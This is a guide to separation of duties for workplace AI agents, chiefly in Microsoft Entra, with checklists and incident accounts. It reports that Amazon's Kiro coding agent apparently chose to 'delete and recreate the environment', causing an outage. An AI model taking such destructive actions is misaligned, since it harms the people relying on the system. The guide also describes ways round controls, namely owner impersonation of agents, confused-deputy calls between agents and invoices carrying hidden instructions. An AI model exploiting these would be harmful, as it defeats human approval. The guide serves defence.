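*Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a revision under which any user in the tenant can create a blueprint and its principal if "Users can create agent blueprints" is set to Yes. Otherwise, users need the Agent ID Developer or Agent ID Administrator role. Microsoft's list of channels and its setup instructions appear to contradict this because they both require one of those roles. They describe the system before the setting existed, and they are still right about tenants where an administrator has turned it off.

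The Microsoft Entra setting that lets users create agent blueprints is set to Yes by default. *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (Redmond, 2026) reported the planned change on 15 October 2026, and Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026) gives November as the starting month. The exact date is less clear. Carius, in *Entra ID Agent Blueprint*, cites a Microsoft notice of 13 October that gave the date as 4 November, but also saw a user create an agent in at least one tenant on 28 October. An administrator should therefore check the setting in the company's own tenant, then try to create a blueprint from an ordinary test account.

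Customers had about three weeks' notice of the change. If a company had restricted the two Agent ID roles and its administrators missed the notice, the number of people who could build agents would have risen from a handful to 2,000 without anyone at the company deciding to allow it.

The new default also lets everyone who can grant access create agents, because every employee can now create them. For example, someone with the Cloud Application Administrator role can grant delegated permissions and can now create the blueprint that receives them. If company policy requires different people to create an agent and grant its access, every such administrator's permissions now violate it, even though nobody's role has changed. A rule that makes the Builder and Access administrator roles mutually exclusive would not detect this, because the permission to create agents no longer comes from a role.

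The open default is tolerable where the later steps are strong, because a new blueprint has no access to anything until someone else connects it to the mailbox or the finance system. The weak point is that the employee who created the blueprint still owns it after its agent gains access. Suppose an employee creates a blueprint in March and an access administrator grants its agent access to the finance system in April. According to Compass Security's findings, the employee could add a secret to the blueprint in May and sign in as the agent, and the logs would show the agent's name. The company can prevent this by moving ownership to a small operations team before anyone grants access.

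### Agents built in Microsoft's own products

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no code. Turning it on for a company automatically adds the blueprint. When an employee builds an agent, Copilot Studio creates the agent's identity. The employee creates no blueprint and needs no Entra role, so setting "Users can create agent blueprints" to No probably won't stop anyone from building agents in Copilot Studio.

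According to Microsoft, administrators could once choose whether new agents in each Copilot Studio environment received an Entra identity. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported on 30 November 2026 that every new agent now gets one and that customers cannot opt out. An employee who saves a new agent in Copilot Studio therefore also creates an account in the company's directory.

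Microsoft describes three ways to restrict Copilot Studio: withholding licenses and blocking trial sign-ups, limiting access to the environments where people build agents, or setting data policies that prevent agents from being published. Copilot Studio's documentation recommends data policies, which let employees build agents but keep anyone from chatting with them. This may be the best option for separation of duties, since someone else controls release. But the invoice agent would start when an email arrives, not through chat, so the company should test whether an unpublished agent with a trigger can still run.

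Microsoft 365 Copilot has a simpler tool for office staff, Agent Builder. A company may not be able to restrict who creates agents with it without also restricting who uses them. When a customer asked how to let everyone use agents but only some people create them, a Microsoft (2026) employee replied in February that one control covered both, so anyone administrators allowed to use agents could also create them.

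The company can restrict sharing instead. Microsoft (2025) added a control over who may create a link that gives the whole organization access to an agent. Since May 2026, according to Collab365's *Microsoft gives tenant admins control over who can receive Copilot agents*, administrators have also been able to set whether every new agent can by default be shared with anyone in the organization, only with named people or groups, or with no one. Employees can still get around these controls by exporting an agent as a ZIP file for a colleague to load into Microsoft Teams. To prevent this, the company also needs to block colleagues from loading such files in the Teams administration settings.

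When an employee shares an agent with specific people, those people automatically get access to the SharePoint files tied to it. If the invoice agent's builder had attached a folder of supplier contracts, a colleague invited to try the agent could open those contracts.

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for professional developers, comes closest to the division of duties described earlier. For the agents it calls autopilots, Microsoft (2026) assigns each stage to a different role. An Azure administrator sets up the platform. A developer creates and publishes a blueprint, and a tenant administrator decides whether to approve it. A manager can then "hire" agents made from the approved blueprint and is responsible for running them. One person could still hold several of these roles unless the company forbids it.

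### Agents from outside suppliers

An employee can also bring in an agent that someone else built. The first time the employee signs in to a supplier's agent, Entra shows a consent page. If the employee accepts, Entra creates a blueprint principal for that agent in the company's tenant, and the principal can create agent identities there.

The supplier keeps the blueprint and its credential, so the builder and everyone who can later change the agent work for another company, and the customer cannot review their roles. Datadog Security Labs notes that the tenant that publishes a blueprint is responsible for securing it for every tenant that uses it. If a supplier's invoice agent served 50 companies and an outsider stole the blueprint's credential, all 50 would be exposed.

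A company that stops its employees from consenting to agents in Microsoft Entra must also stop them from consenting to ordinary applications. An employee who wanted a new scheduling tool would then have to ask IT for it. For companies that find this too disruptive, Microsoft suggests leaving consent on and blocking unapproved agents with Conditional Access, the rules that Entra applies when an account requests a token.

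This alternative restricts the use of agents but not their creation. The supplier's principal still appears in the tenant, and Microsoft notes that Conditional Access does not apply when a blueprint requests a token to create agent identities. A policy aimed at agent identities also does not cover agents that act on behalf of a signed-in employee, because Entra then evaluates the employee's account. The company would need another policy that stops people from signing in to agents. The *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* tracker also lists a license requirement, either Microsoft 365 E7 or a combination that includes Microsoft Agent 365.

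Turning consent off is probably worth the extra requests to IT for a company mainly worried about an agent with access to payments. A company whose staff adopt new online tools every week might reasonably leave consent on, if it pays for the licenses and tests the policies.

### Other platforms

Entra's settings don't prevent an employee from building an agent on another company's platform. Microsoft publishes instructions for giving Entra identities to agents built on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, and on the automation tool n8n, but those agents work without an Entra identity. A company therefore has to check, for each platform it uses, who can create an agent by default, who can share it, and whether an administrator must approve it first.

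ServiceNow sells software for IT, personnel and customer service work, and its customers can build agents by describing them in ordinary language. According to AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, an entry in a catalogue of agent products, the person designing an agent sets who can find or start it and which data it can use. One person could build an agent, set its access and publish it on the same form, unless the company's ServiceNow roles prevent it. The entry mentions human approval of steps an agent takes while running, but not approval before the agent is put into use.

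Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, where developers build agents in code, have the opposite default to Entra's. Their access systems deny any action unless a policy allows it, so a new user cannot create an agent, or call someone else's, until an administrator gives permission. Both also require a separate permission to let a program run with a particular account's authority, so a company can let a developer write an agent while somebody else decides which account it may run under.

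These rules are older than agents and apply to cloud software in general. They help much less if the company takes the common shortcut of giving developers broad roles that include both permissions. Someone with permission to create agents can also keep creating them without anyone approving each one. The company has to add that approval step itself, for example by letting only a release program create agents in the live system and requiring a second person to approve each release.

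### Agents on an employee's own computer

An employee can also install an agent on a laptop and let it work through accounts that are already signed in. The agent might read the screen and operate the web browser, or run commands as the employee. This creates no blueprint or agent identity, so the settings described above don't block it. In Entra and the finance system, the agent's actions appear under the employee's account.

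Connecting such an agent to the mailbox through Microsoft's programming interface would normally require a registered application and consent, so those two settings might still block it. They would not block an agent that reads the invoices through the employee's browser.

The company has to use other controls, such as deciding which programs may run on its laptops and which outside AI services its network allows. It can also limit the damage by restricting the employee's accounts, since a local agent can reach only what those accounts can reach. If the finance system requires a supervisor to release every payment, that rule also covers payments drafted by a local agent. However, the supervisor won't know that software drafted the payment and may check it less carefully than one submitted under an agent's name.

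An outright ban on local agents would be hard to enforce. A company might do better to allow one or two vetted programs for self-service work and keep them off the computers of people who can release payments.

### The agent administrator is a privileged role

The people who manage these settings may be able to bypass them. Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role, which was officially limited to managing blueprints, agent identities and the accounts attached to them.

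In February 2026, researchers at Silverfort, a company that sells identity security software, found that the Agent ID Administrator role could be used to take over applications unrelated to agents. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how someone with only this role could become the owner of such an application's account, add a credential, and sign in as the application with all its access. If the application had administrator rights over the whole tenant, that person would gain them too.

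Silverfort explains that Microsoft built agent identities as a special type of service principal, an account used by a program. The role included permission to change the owners of agent identities, and the check on that permission apparently did not distinguish agents from other programs. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March, and the fix had reached all customers by 9 April. The Hacker News reported that Entra now returns a "Forbidden" message in response to such attempts.

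Silverfort sells protection against this kind of problem, but Microsoft confirmed the finding and paid a reward for it. The researchers also noticed that Microsoft's documentation described the role as privileged, but the administration website did not mark it that way. An administrator choosing a role for a colleague there might well have assumed this one was harmless.

In demonstrations in late May, several weeks after the fix, Compass Security found that people with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role could perform every action it tried on a blueprint. It advises companies to treat both roles as highly privileged, because their holders can take over agents and use the agents' access. The research took about two weeks and the product changes quickly, so details may differ now. For example, the firm found that Cloud Application Administrators could not control agent objects,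 but Microsoft's management page lists that role as able to manage agent identities.

The AI Administrator role has since gained more power. According to Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, its holders can create, change and delete agents and manage their credentials, although a more senior administrator must still approve application permissions for Microsoft Graph. Asböck's (2026) *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID* reported in September that holders could also grant delegated permissions to applications and agents on the organization's behalf. One person can now create an agent and give it permission to act with signed-in employees' access.

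This role is a real version of the Platform administrator role in the earlier example, which broke the company's policy although no role rule flagged it. The company should give it to very few people, and to no one who builds or approves agents. Builders can use the narrower Agent ID Developer role. Someone outside the agent team should review what AI Administrators do, since an AI Administrator could otherwise create and connect an agent without having to explain it to anyone else.

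### A checklist for the invoice agent

Suppose the company decides that a finance systems analyst will build the invoice agent in Entra and that nobody else in finance may create agents with access to payments. An administrator would take the following steps, checking each restriction with an ordinary employee's test account.

1. Set "Users can create agent blueprints" to No and give the analyst the Agent ID Developer role. The test account should be unable to create a blueprint.
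2. Turn off application registration for ordinary users, so that nobody can run an agent under an application account instead. Give the Application Developer role to the few people who need it.
3. List every program that has permission to create blueprints or agent identities. Remove the permission where nobody can explain it, and record who can change each remaining program.
4. In Copilot Studio, block trial sign-ups, limit access to building environments, and set a data policy that prevents publishing. Build an agent that starts when an email arrives and check that it cannot run unpublished.
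5. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, limit sharing to named people, and in Teams stop employees from loading agents from files. Try to pass an agent to a colleague both ways.
6. Turn off user consent to outside applications and send requests to IT. Sign in to a supplier's agent with the test account and check that no blueprint principal appears.
7. On every other platform where staff can build agents, find out who can create and share them. Remove broad developer roles from people who also have access to the finance system.
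8. Decide which agent programs may run on finance laptops, and confirm that the finance system refuses to release a payment without a supervisor.
9. List everyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role. Neither the analyst nor the approver should be on the list.
10. Before anyone gives the invoice agent access to the mailbox or the finance system, move ownership of its blueprint from the analyst to the operations team, and check for credentials that the team did not add.
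11. Look for the tests in Entra's audit log. Entra records a new agent identity as an added service principal and a new blueprint as an added application, so a search for the word "agent" may miss both.

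## Granting an agent its permissions

The finance systems analyst has built the invoice agent, and the operations team now owns its blueprint, but the agent still needs permission to read the mailbox and purchase orders and to draft payments. Someone other than the analyst should grant these permissions, because builders want their agents to work, and the quickest way to clear an error message is often to ask for more access than the task needs.

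Whoever is responsible for a system should normally decide which agents may use it, because that person knows what each permission allows. A mail administrator would know that Microsoft Graph's application permission for reading mail covers every mailbox in the company unless someone restricts it. An analyst who has only used an agent with one mailbox could easily miss that. A finance systems manager would know whether permission to draft payments also lets an account edit suppliers' bank details.

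Managers who grant permissions get blamed for leaks but get little credit for faster invoicing, so they may refuse reasonable requests. Requiring the builder to explain what the agent will do with each permission helps, because the manager can then refuse one without rejecting the whole agent.

### Whose access the agent uses

An agent can act with a signed-in employee's access, known as delegated access, or with its own. With delegated access, it can do only what both the employee and the agent have permission to do:

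delegated access = employee's rights ∩ permissions granted to the agent

Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* calls this the "least privileged intersection". Suppose an agent has permission to draft and release payments. When a clerk who may only draft payments uses it, the agent can only draft them. When a supervisor who may also release payments uses it, the agent can do both. The access administrator therefore has to consider the person with the broadest permissions who might use the agent.

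Delegated access preserves finance's existing separation of duties, because the agent can't combine powers that no single employee holds. But a malicious invoice could still trick the agent into misusing the employee's powers.

Unlike ordinary applications, agent identities cannot ask an employee for consent on the spot, according to *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), a record of an August change to Microsoft's documentation. Someone has to authorize an agent's delegated permissions in advance through the blueprint. This suits separation of duties, since the person using the agent no longer decides what it may do.

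The invoice agent starts when an email arrives, with nobody signed in, so it needs its own access:

own access = permissions granted directly ∪ permissions inherited from the blueprint

Microsoft explains that when an administrator grants a permission to a blueprint principal, every current and future agent identity made from that blueprint receives it, provided the blueprint lists the relevant system as inheritable. A company with an invoice agent in each of three offices can therefore approve their shared permissions once. But if the blueprint's owner later creates a fourth agent, it starts with the same access without anyone having decided whether it should.

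The builder's side also controls the list of inheritable systems. If an administrator grants a sensitive permission for a system that is not on the list, no agent receives it. Compass Security found that blueprint owners could add inheritable permissions themselves, so an owner could later activate that grant for every agent. For anything involving payments, it is safer to grant each permission directly to one agent identity. In a similar example from Microsoft, the developer of a privileged operations agent leaves inheritance off, so each installation needs a new decision.

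Inherited permissions are also easy to overlook. Microsoft notes that they appear only in the tokens the agent receives, not on the agent identity in Entra's administration website or through Graph, though Semperis reports that the beta version of Graph now lists them. An administrator who looks only at the agent's own page could wrongly conclude that it has no access to the finance system.

Microsoft bars agents from some powers altogether, such as the Global Administrator role and permission to edit all user accounts. The access administrator can't rely on these blocks to catch bad requests, though. Compass Security managed to assign agents most of the permissions it tried, including some with much the same effect as blocked ones. Microsoft also lets agents hold the AI Administrator role, which allows them to create other agents and grant them delegated permissions.

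### Owners, sponsors and managers

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent among three roles. Some agents have a second account, called a user account, for services that expect a human user. The manager's role mainly concerns that account.

| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for | Technical upkeep | Why the agent exists and whether it should continue | The agent's place in the company's hierarchy |
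| Required | No | Yes | No |
| Who can hold the role | Named people or programs, but not groups | People or certain kinds of group | One person |
| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Request access | Yes | Yes | Only for the agent's user account |
| Appoint others | Owners and sponsors | Sponsors | No |
| Switch the agent off | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete it permanently | Yes | No | No |

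Microsoft contradicts itself about whether a sponsor can re-enable a disabled agent. It lists enabling agents among the sponsor's powers, but also says only owners can re-enable them. A company should test whether sponsors can do this, because re-enabling an agent should be the approver's decision.

None of the three roles includes the power to approve access, but a builder may start out as both sponsor and owner. By default, a person who creates an agent becomes its sponsor unless they name someone else or hold an agent administration role. A person who creates a blueprint also becomes that blueprint's owner, and an owner can change the sponsor later.

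For the invoice agent, the company could name two members of the operations team as owners and the head of accounts payable as sponsor. The finance systems manager should have neither role, so that they can judge the agent's requests independently.

### Access packages

An administrator can give an agent permissions one at a time, but Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that such direct grants bypass approval and last indefinitely. Microsoft's alternative is the access package, a bundle of permissions with rules about who may request it, who must approve the request and when the access ends.

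The company could create a package called "Invoice drafting". The head of accounts payable requests it for the agent, the finance systems manager approves the request, and then a security reviewer approves it. The access lasts six months. Shortly before it ends, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension. The company can require fresh approval for the extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access.

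Packages for agents can include group memberships, Entra roles and API permissions. Microsoft excludes SAP roles, SharePoint site roles and roles inside other applications. If the company runs its finances on SAP, an SAP administrator may have to grant the agent the right to draft payments there, and the package's approval and expiry rules would not apply to that right.

Microsoft's *Change approval and requestor information settings for an access package* states that approvers cannot approve their own requests. One person may still be able to get around the separation in several ways:

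| Action | Who can do it | How one person might get around the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Request a package | The agent, its owner or its sponsor | An owner who is also an approver could have the agent send the request |
| Approve a request | One listed approver at each of up to three stages | The company might list the same person at two stages |
| Assign a package directly | An administrator | No second person takes part if the package's rules don't require approval |
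| Change a package's rules | The package's manager, among others | The manager could add rules that require no approval, then request the package for their own agent |
| Grant permissions outside packages | Administrators who can consent to them | The package's rules don't apply |

Microsoft says its ban on self-approval applies to a person who is both requestor and approver. An organization should test whether the ban also blocks an owner from approving a request their agent sent. Never listing an agent's owner or sponsor as an approver would be simpler.

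Senior administrators used to be able to skip approval, but Microsoft's *MC847883* (2024) announced a setting to stop them, starting that August. People who manage access packages can still rewrite the rules, and a sample script in Microsoft's *Change request settings for an access package in entitlement management* creates a policy with no approval and no end date. These managers therefore shouldn't build, own or sponsor agents, and someone else should receive an alert when the rules change.

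### Two agents that pass separately and fail together

An administrator can also mark an access package as incompatible with another package or with a group, according to Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management*. Anyone who already has one can't then request the other.

Each incompatibility rule works in only one direction. If the package for releasing payments lists the package for editing bank details as incompatible, an agent with the editing package can't request the payment package. An agent with the payment package can still request the editing package unless the administrator adds the reverse rule. A new rule doesn't remove combinations that agents already have, although the administrator can download a list of them. The rules also don't cover permissions granted directly, outside any package or listed group.

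Even with every rule in place, the check covers only one identity at a time. Suppose the company also adds a supplier agent, which reads suppliers' emails and updates their records, including bank details, and a payment agent, which releases payments. Suppliers often ask whether the company has paid them, so a builder lets the supplier agent call the payment agent to find out.

| Agent | Its own permission | Permission it can reach by calling | Check on its own permissions | Check including reachable permissions |
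|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent | Edit bank details | Release payments | Passes | Fails |
| Payment agent | Release payments | None | Passes | Passes |

A fraudster could email the supplier agent new bank details and an urgent request for payment. The agent might change the record and ask the payment agent to pay the outstanding invoice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this pattern, in which an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. This is a form of Hardy's confused deputy problem in which the request comes from another agent instead of a customer.

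The builder could instruct the payment agent to refuse such requests, but instructions are a weak control. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examines agents whose technical permissions are broader than their assigned work, and notes that process, review and convention, not software, enforce those assignments. *MasDrift* (2026) illustrates how a user's limits can weaken and disappear as agents pass a task to one another, even though the goal survives every handoff.

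### Checking access through other agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence which. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. If two agents can message each other directly, Parisel treats the influence as going both ways, because a reply can change what the caller does next. On this stricter view, the payment agent fails too, because its reply could lead the supplier agent to edit a bank account.

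To keep the map manageable, Parisel scores each connection by how far apart the agents' permissions are in the company's structure, and drops connections that score below a threshold the company chooses. The distance between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and increases with sensitivity. Only the whole company contains both a finance record and an engineering record, so D is 0 and d is at least 1/2. For two records in a finance department one level below the whole company, D is 1 and d is at most 1/4.

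A check for separation of duties should use a threshold of zero, which keeps every connection, because payment fraud can happen entirely inside one department. A company might set the threshold at 1/2 to catch connections between departments, but this would drop the connection between the supplier agent and the payment agent if both had permissions only within finance.

The test itself is then simple. It is the direct check that Li and colleagues described for k = 2, applied to everything a party can reach instead of only what it holds. The company could run it as follows:

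1. Write down the combinations of permissions that no single party may have, such as editing bank details and releasing payments.
2. List each agent's permissions, including inherited ones and any that an administrator granted inside the finance system.
3. Draw an arrow from each agent to every agent that it can call, start or influence through a shared record. Add a return arrow if the other agent's replies could change what the first one does.
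4. Add people. Draw an arrow from each blueprint owner to every agent made from that blueprint, because the owner can add a credential and sign in as the agent.
5. Starting from each agent and each person, follow the arrows as far as they go and collect all the permissions along the way, including the starting party's own.
6. Flag every starting point whose collection contains a forbidden combination.
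7. Remove a permission or a connection, or add a control that blocks the forbidden request, then run the check again. Repeat it before every new grant or connection.

Adding people to a map of agents catches problems the map would otherwise miss. If one analyst owns the blueprints for both the agent that edits bank details and the agent that releases payments, the analyst can do both, even if the agents never communicate.

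A flag means only that a combination is possible. Parisel makes the same point about the influence map, which shows exposure but doesn't establish that one agent can command another. If dozens of agents share a mailbox or file store, nearly all of them will be connected and the list of flags will be long, so the company should probably start with permissions that can move money.

The fix is simple in this case because the supplier agent only needs to check whether an invoice has been paid. The company can give it a read-only view of payment status and remove the call to the payment agent.

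If the call were necessary, the payment agent could act with the permissions of whoever made the original request. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing risks between workplace agents, gives an example of this fix, in which the workflow passes along the requester's permissions when one agent delegates to another. The finance system would then refuse a payment request that came from a supplier's email, because the supplier has no permission to release payments.

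Some failures involve no forbidden combination of permissions. In the main example from Ma and colleagues, several customer service agents each give a customer a credit within their own limit, but the credits together exceed the company's cap. The map would show nothing wrong because the agents all have the same modest permission. Surapani and colleagues list limiting combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. For payments, the finance system can at least keep a running total for each supplier and refuse any payment that would take the total above the cap, whichever agent requests it.

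A permission check at the start of a task will also miss any permission removed later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that such changes interrupt agents mid-task.

### Shortcuts that bypass the decision

Builders under pressure to get an agent working often take shortcuts that give it access without a separate permission decision. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes several of these shortcuts as old security mistakes that are returning with agents.

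If a builder gives an agent a colleague's password, the account has two users, but the access administrator approved only one. Their actions look the same in the logs, so nobody can check whether two parties took part in a payment or only one.

A permanent key that a program uses to reach another system typically works for anyone who has a copy, until someone cancels it. NIST's specialists note that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A builder who moves to another team could keep using the agent's access long after the reason for it has gone. Short-lived tokens reduce this risk, as do tokens that work only for the software that requested them.

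An overly broad grant can defeat separation of duties even when the right person approved it. Suppose the finance systems manager gives the invoice agent full access to the finance system because that is quicker than working out how to grant only the permission to draft payments. The builder can then make the agent release payments by changing its instructions, without requesting new permissions. In practice, the builder is deciding what the agent may do within the finance system.

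If the agent runs under the builder's own account, it gets all of the builder's access without anyone deciding to grant it.

Some companies try to compensate for these shortcuts by having the agent ask its user for permission as it works. NIST's specialists compare these requests to attacks that flood people with sign-in prompts until they approve one. Asking the user also puts the access decision back with someone who has a reason to approve it, because the user wants the task finished.

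### The BodySnatcher flaw

ServiceNow used to give customers an example agent that could create records in any table of their system. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security software company, found that an outsider who knew only an administrator's email address could use this agent to create a new administrator account. AppOmni called the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

AppOmni traces the flaw to several design choices that were much worse in combination. ServiceNow used the same secret for the relevant connections in every customer's system. Anyone with that secret could impersonate any user by giving the user's email address, without a second proof of identity. The agent, if active, would then work for the impersonator even if the customer had never made it available in a chat channel.

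The agent asked for confirmation before creating each record. But the request and the confirmation both came through the impersonated account, so the outsider could confirm their own request without involving a second person.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secret and removing the agent. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported no known cases of exploitation.

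A separate decision about the agent's access could have limited the damage, though it would not have stopped the impersonation, which was a failure to check identity. The agent was acting for a user, so it should have had only the access that both the user's rights and its own permissions allowed. Once the outsider was posing as an administrator, the user's rights covered almost everything, and only the agent's own permissions could have limited its access. Those permissions covered every table, but an access administrator would have had good reason to exclude the tables for user accounts and roles.

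Customers had little chance to make that decision because the agent came with the software. A company should treat a supplier's built-in agents like any other new agent and keep them off until someone approves their access. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow agents, also recommends turning on ServiceNow's approval step for new agents.

### The Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers gave it access tokens for Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft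 OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

The attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were valid. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

A separate grant decision would not have prevented the theft, and a stolen token works no matter how many people approved it. A six-month expiry date would also have done little against an attack that lasted about ten days. Tokens that worked only for Drift's own software might have stopped it.

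A careful access administrator could have reduced what the attackers got. The attackers queried support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities. An administrator who asked what a chat agent needed might have let it add new contacts and look up a few fields, but not read every support case. The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connection, but those permissions were narrower, so the attackers could reach only the individual Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift.

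The attackers then searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon Web Services. If a customer's staff had pasted a password into a support case, anyone with permission to read the case could use it to get into another system. A company that maps what its agents can access should therefore include every system that can be opened with credentials the agents can read.

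## Reviewing and approving a new agent

The invoice agent now has permission to read the mailbox and purchase orders and to draft payments, but nobody has decided whether it should go into use. Each person involved so far looked at one part of it, so the approver is the first who has to judge the whole agent. The finance systems manager, for example, judged whether an invoice agent should be able to draft payments, but had no reason to read the analyst's instructions about when to draft one.

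### What goes into an approval request

The builder usually writes the approval request, so the approver needs ways to check it. The table lists ten items for the request, using the invoice agent as an example.

| Item | Invoice agent | What the approver checks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Match suppliers' invoices to purchase orders and draft payments | Does the sponsor agree that the company needs this? |
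| Instructions | The full text, not a summary | Could two people read any line differently? |
| Model | The AI model's name and version | Did the builder test this version, and can the supplier replace it without notice? |
| Tools | Read mail, find a purchase order, draft a payment | Does the task need every tool? |
| Data | Invoices, purchase orders, supplier records | Can outsiders write to any of it? |
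| Access | Permissions exported from Entra and the finance system | Do they match what the access administrator meant to grant? |
| Users | Starts when mail arrives; accounts payable staff see the results | Who else could start it or read its output? |
| Tests | All results, including failures | Did the builder try invoices that the agent should refuse? |
| Worst plausible action | Draft payments for fake invoices from a supplier already on file | Who would notice, and before or after the money left? |
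| Off switch | The operations team, the supervisor or the helpdesk can disable the agent identity | Has anyone tried it? |

The access list should come from the systems themselves, because the builder may not know everything a tool can reach. *Who Approved That Agent?*, a post by Crest Data, which sets up ServiceNow software for clients, describes a lab agent with four harmless-looking tools. The company's engineers traced the programs behind those tools and found that the agent could reach 23 tables. Two were personnel tables that nobody had meant to include, accessible through a shared script that people had reused for years. An approver who read only the list of tools would have missed them.

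Instructions need as much attention as program code, since they determine what the agent does with its access. Crest Data's example of a risky instruction is "gather all relevant context", which sets no limit on where the agent looks. Our analyst might have written "resolve small differences between the invoice and the purchase order", thinking of rounding errors, but the model could treat a 10% price increase as small. The approver should ask for a more precise rule, such as sending any invoice that differs by more than $5 to a clerk.

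The tests should include a duplicate invoice, an unknown supplier, a price above the agreed one and an invoice with a hidden instruction to treat the order as matched. Since an agent may act differently on identical inputs, the builder should run each test several times. The approver should also add a test the builder has never seen, because the builder may have adjusted the agent's instructions until the known tests passed.

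A sensible order of review puts quick checks first and uses each answer to decide what to look for next:

1. Check that the request is complete and that the sponsor supports the purpose.
2. Read the exported access list, the data sources and the users. These determine the agent's risk tier.
3. Write down the worst thing the agent could do with that access, even if its instructions forbid it. Only then read the builder's answer.
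4. Read the instructions, tools and model version together, looking for ways the agent could end up doing that worst thing.
5. Check the test results, rerun a few tests and add a new one.
6. Have someone switch the agent off while it is working.

The approver then approves the agent, approves it with conditions, or rejects it and explains why. The decision should identify the exact version of the instructions, tools, model and access that the approver saw. If it is recorded only as "invoice agent approved", nobody can later tell whether the approval covered a changed instruction.

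### Approval before building, access and publication

A company can ask for approval at up to three points, and different faults are visible at each one.

| Approval | What the approver can see | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | A description of the task and the access it would need | Agents that duplicate another one, use forbidden data or have no sponsor | Faults in the agent itself |
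| Before access | The design, the tools and the permissions requested | Excessive permissions and dangerous combinations | Bad behavior within the permissions |
| Before publication | The finished agent, its test results and its users | Vague instructions, failed tests and too wide an audience | Faults that appear only in live use |

Rejecting an agent at the first approval wastes the least work, because someone has only spent time describing the idea. The head of accounts payable might know, for example, that the finance system's supplier will add invoice matching next quarter, in which case nobody needs to build an agent to do it. But an approver at this stage has no instructions to read or results to check, so approving the idea shouldn't count as approving the agent.

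The access decision in the previous section is the second approval and comes before the final one, so an agent can have working access to the finance system before anyone has judged its behavior. The company can avoid this by giving a test copy of the agent a separate identity that can access only a test mailbox and a test finance system. The access administrator approves the live permissions but does not activate them until the final approval.

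The last approval covers the most, but by then the builder has finished the work and colleagues may be waiting for it. An approver who supported the original idea may be reluctant to reject the finished agent. For agents that handle money, the company could have one person review the idea and another review the finished agent. For a simple agent that a team shares, one approval before publication is probably enough, provided the builder can't give the agent access before then.

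### Two published approval processes

*Control 2.8*, the guidance for financial firms that requires four people for each enterprise agent, also has a fifth role, the Platform Admin, who configures the system but may not create, review, approve or deploy agents. *Control 2.8* recommends using the approval software to prevent creators from approving their own work, and giving administrators their powers only while they need them. It also suggests running the same evaluations before and after a change in access, to detect changes in an agent's behavior.

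Separating the reviewer from the approver helps when the questions are technical. A security specialist can report that an agent reads mail from strangers, and a finance controller can decide whether the company accepts that risk. But the guidance doesn't specify what the reviewer should examine.

Crest Data's process concentrates on that examination, and the company has built a prototype with four checks, which it calls gates. The first uses an AI model to flag vague or risky instructions. The second lists what each tool can do and with whose credentials. The third traces the programs behind each tool to find everything the agent can reach. The fourth compares the findings with written rules, such as one that bars agents handling IT incidents from reaching personnel tables. The result is one of the three decisions above.

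Crest Data sells this kind of work, but it is fairly open about the prototype's faults. Human reviewers dismiss about a fifth of the warnings about instructions. When a program works out a table's name only as it runs, the prototype can report only that the agent's reach is unknown. Crest Data also found that every organization it worked with had a different view of who should own the process. In our example the approver should own it, because a builder who controlled the checks could loosen a rule to get an agent approved.

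A company could use *Control 2.8* to decide who takes part in the review and Crest Data's gates to decide what they look at. *Control 2.8* is a framework for firms to adopt and Crest Data's gates are a prototype, so neither shows how approval worked at a company over several years.

### Peer review at Amazon after the Kiro outage

Amazon added a requirement for a second person's approval after an incident with Kiro, its coding agent. The Financial Times reported that a system in Amazon Web Services (AWS) was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro change it. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval,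 as they normally would.

Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. It told the Financial Times that by default Kiro asks for authorization before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

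The two accounts disagree more about blame than about events. In both, an engineer had too much access, and the agent used it. Kiro requests authorization by default, but the request goes to the engineer already using the tool, so it would not have brought in a second person.

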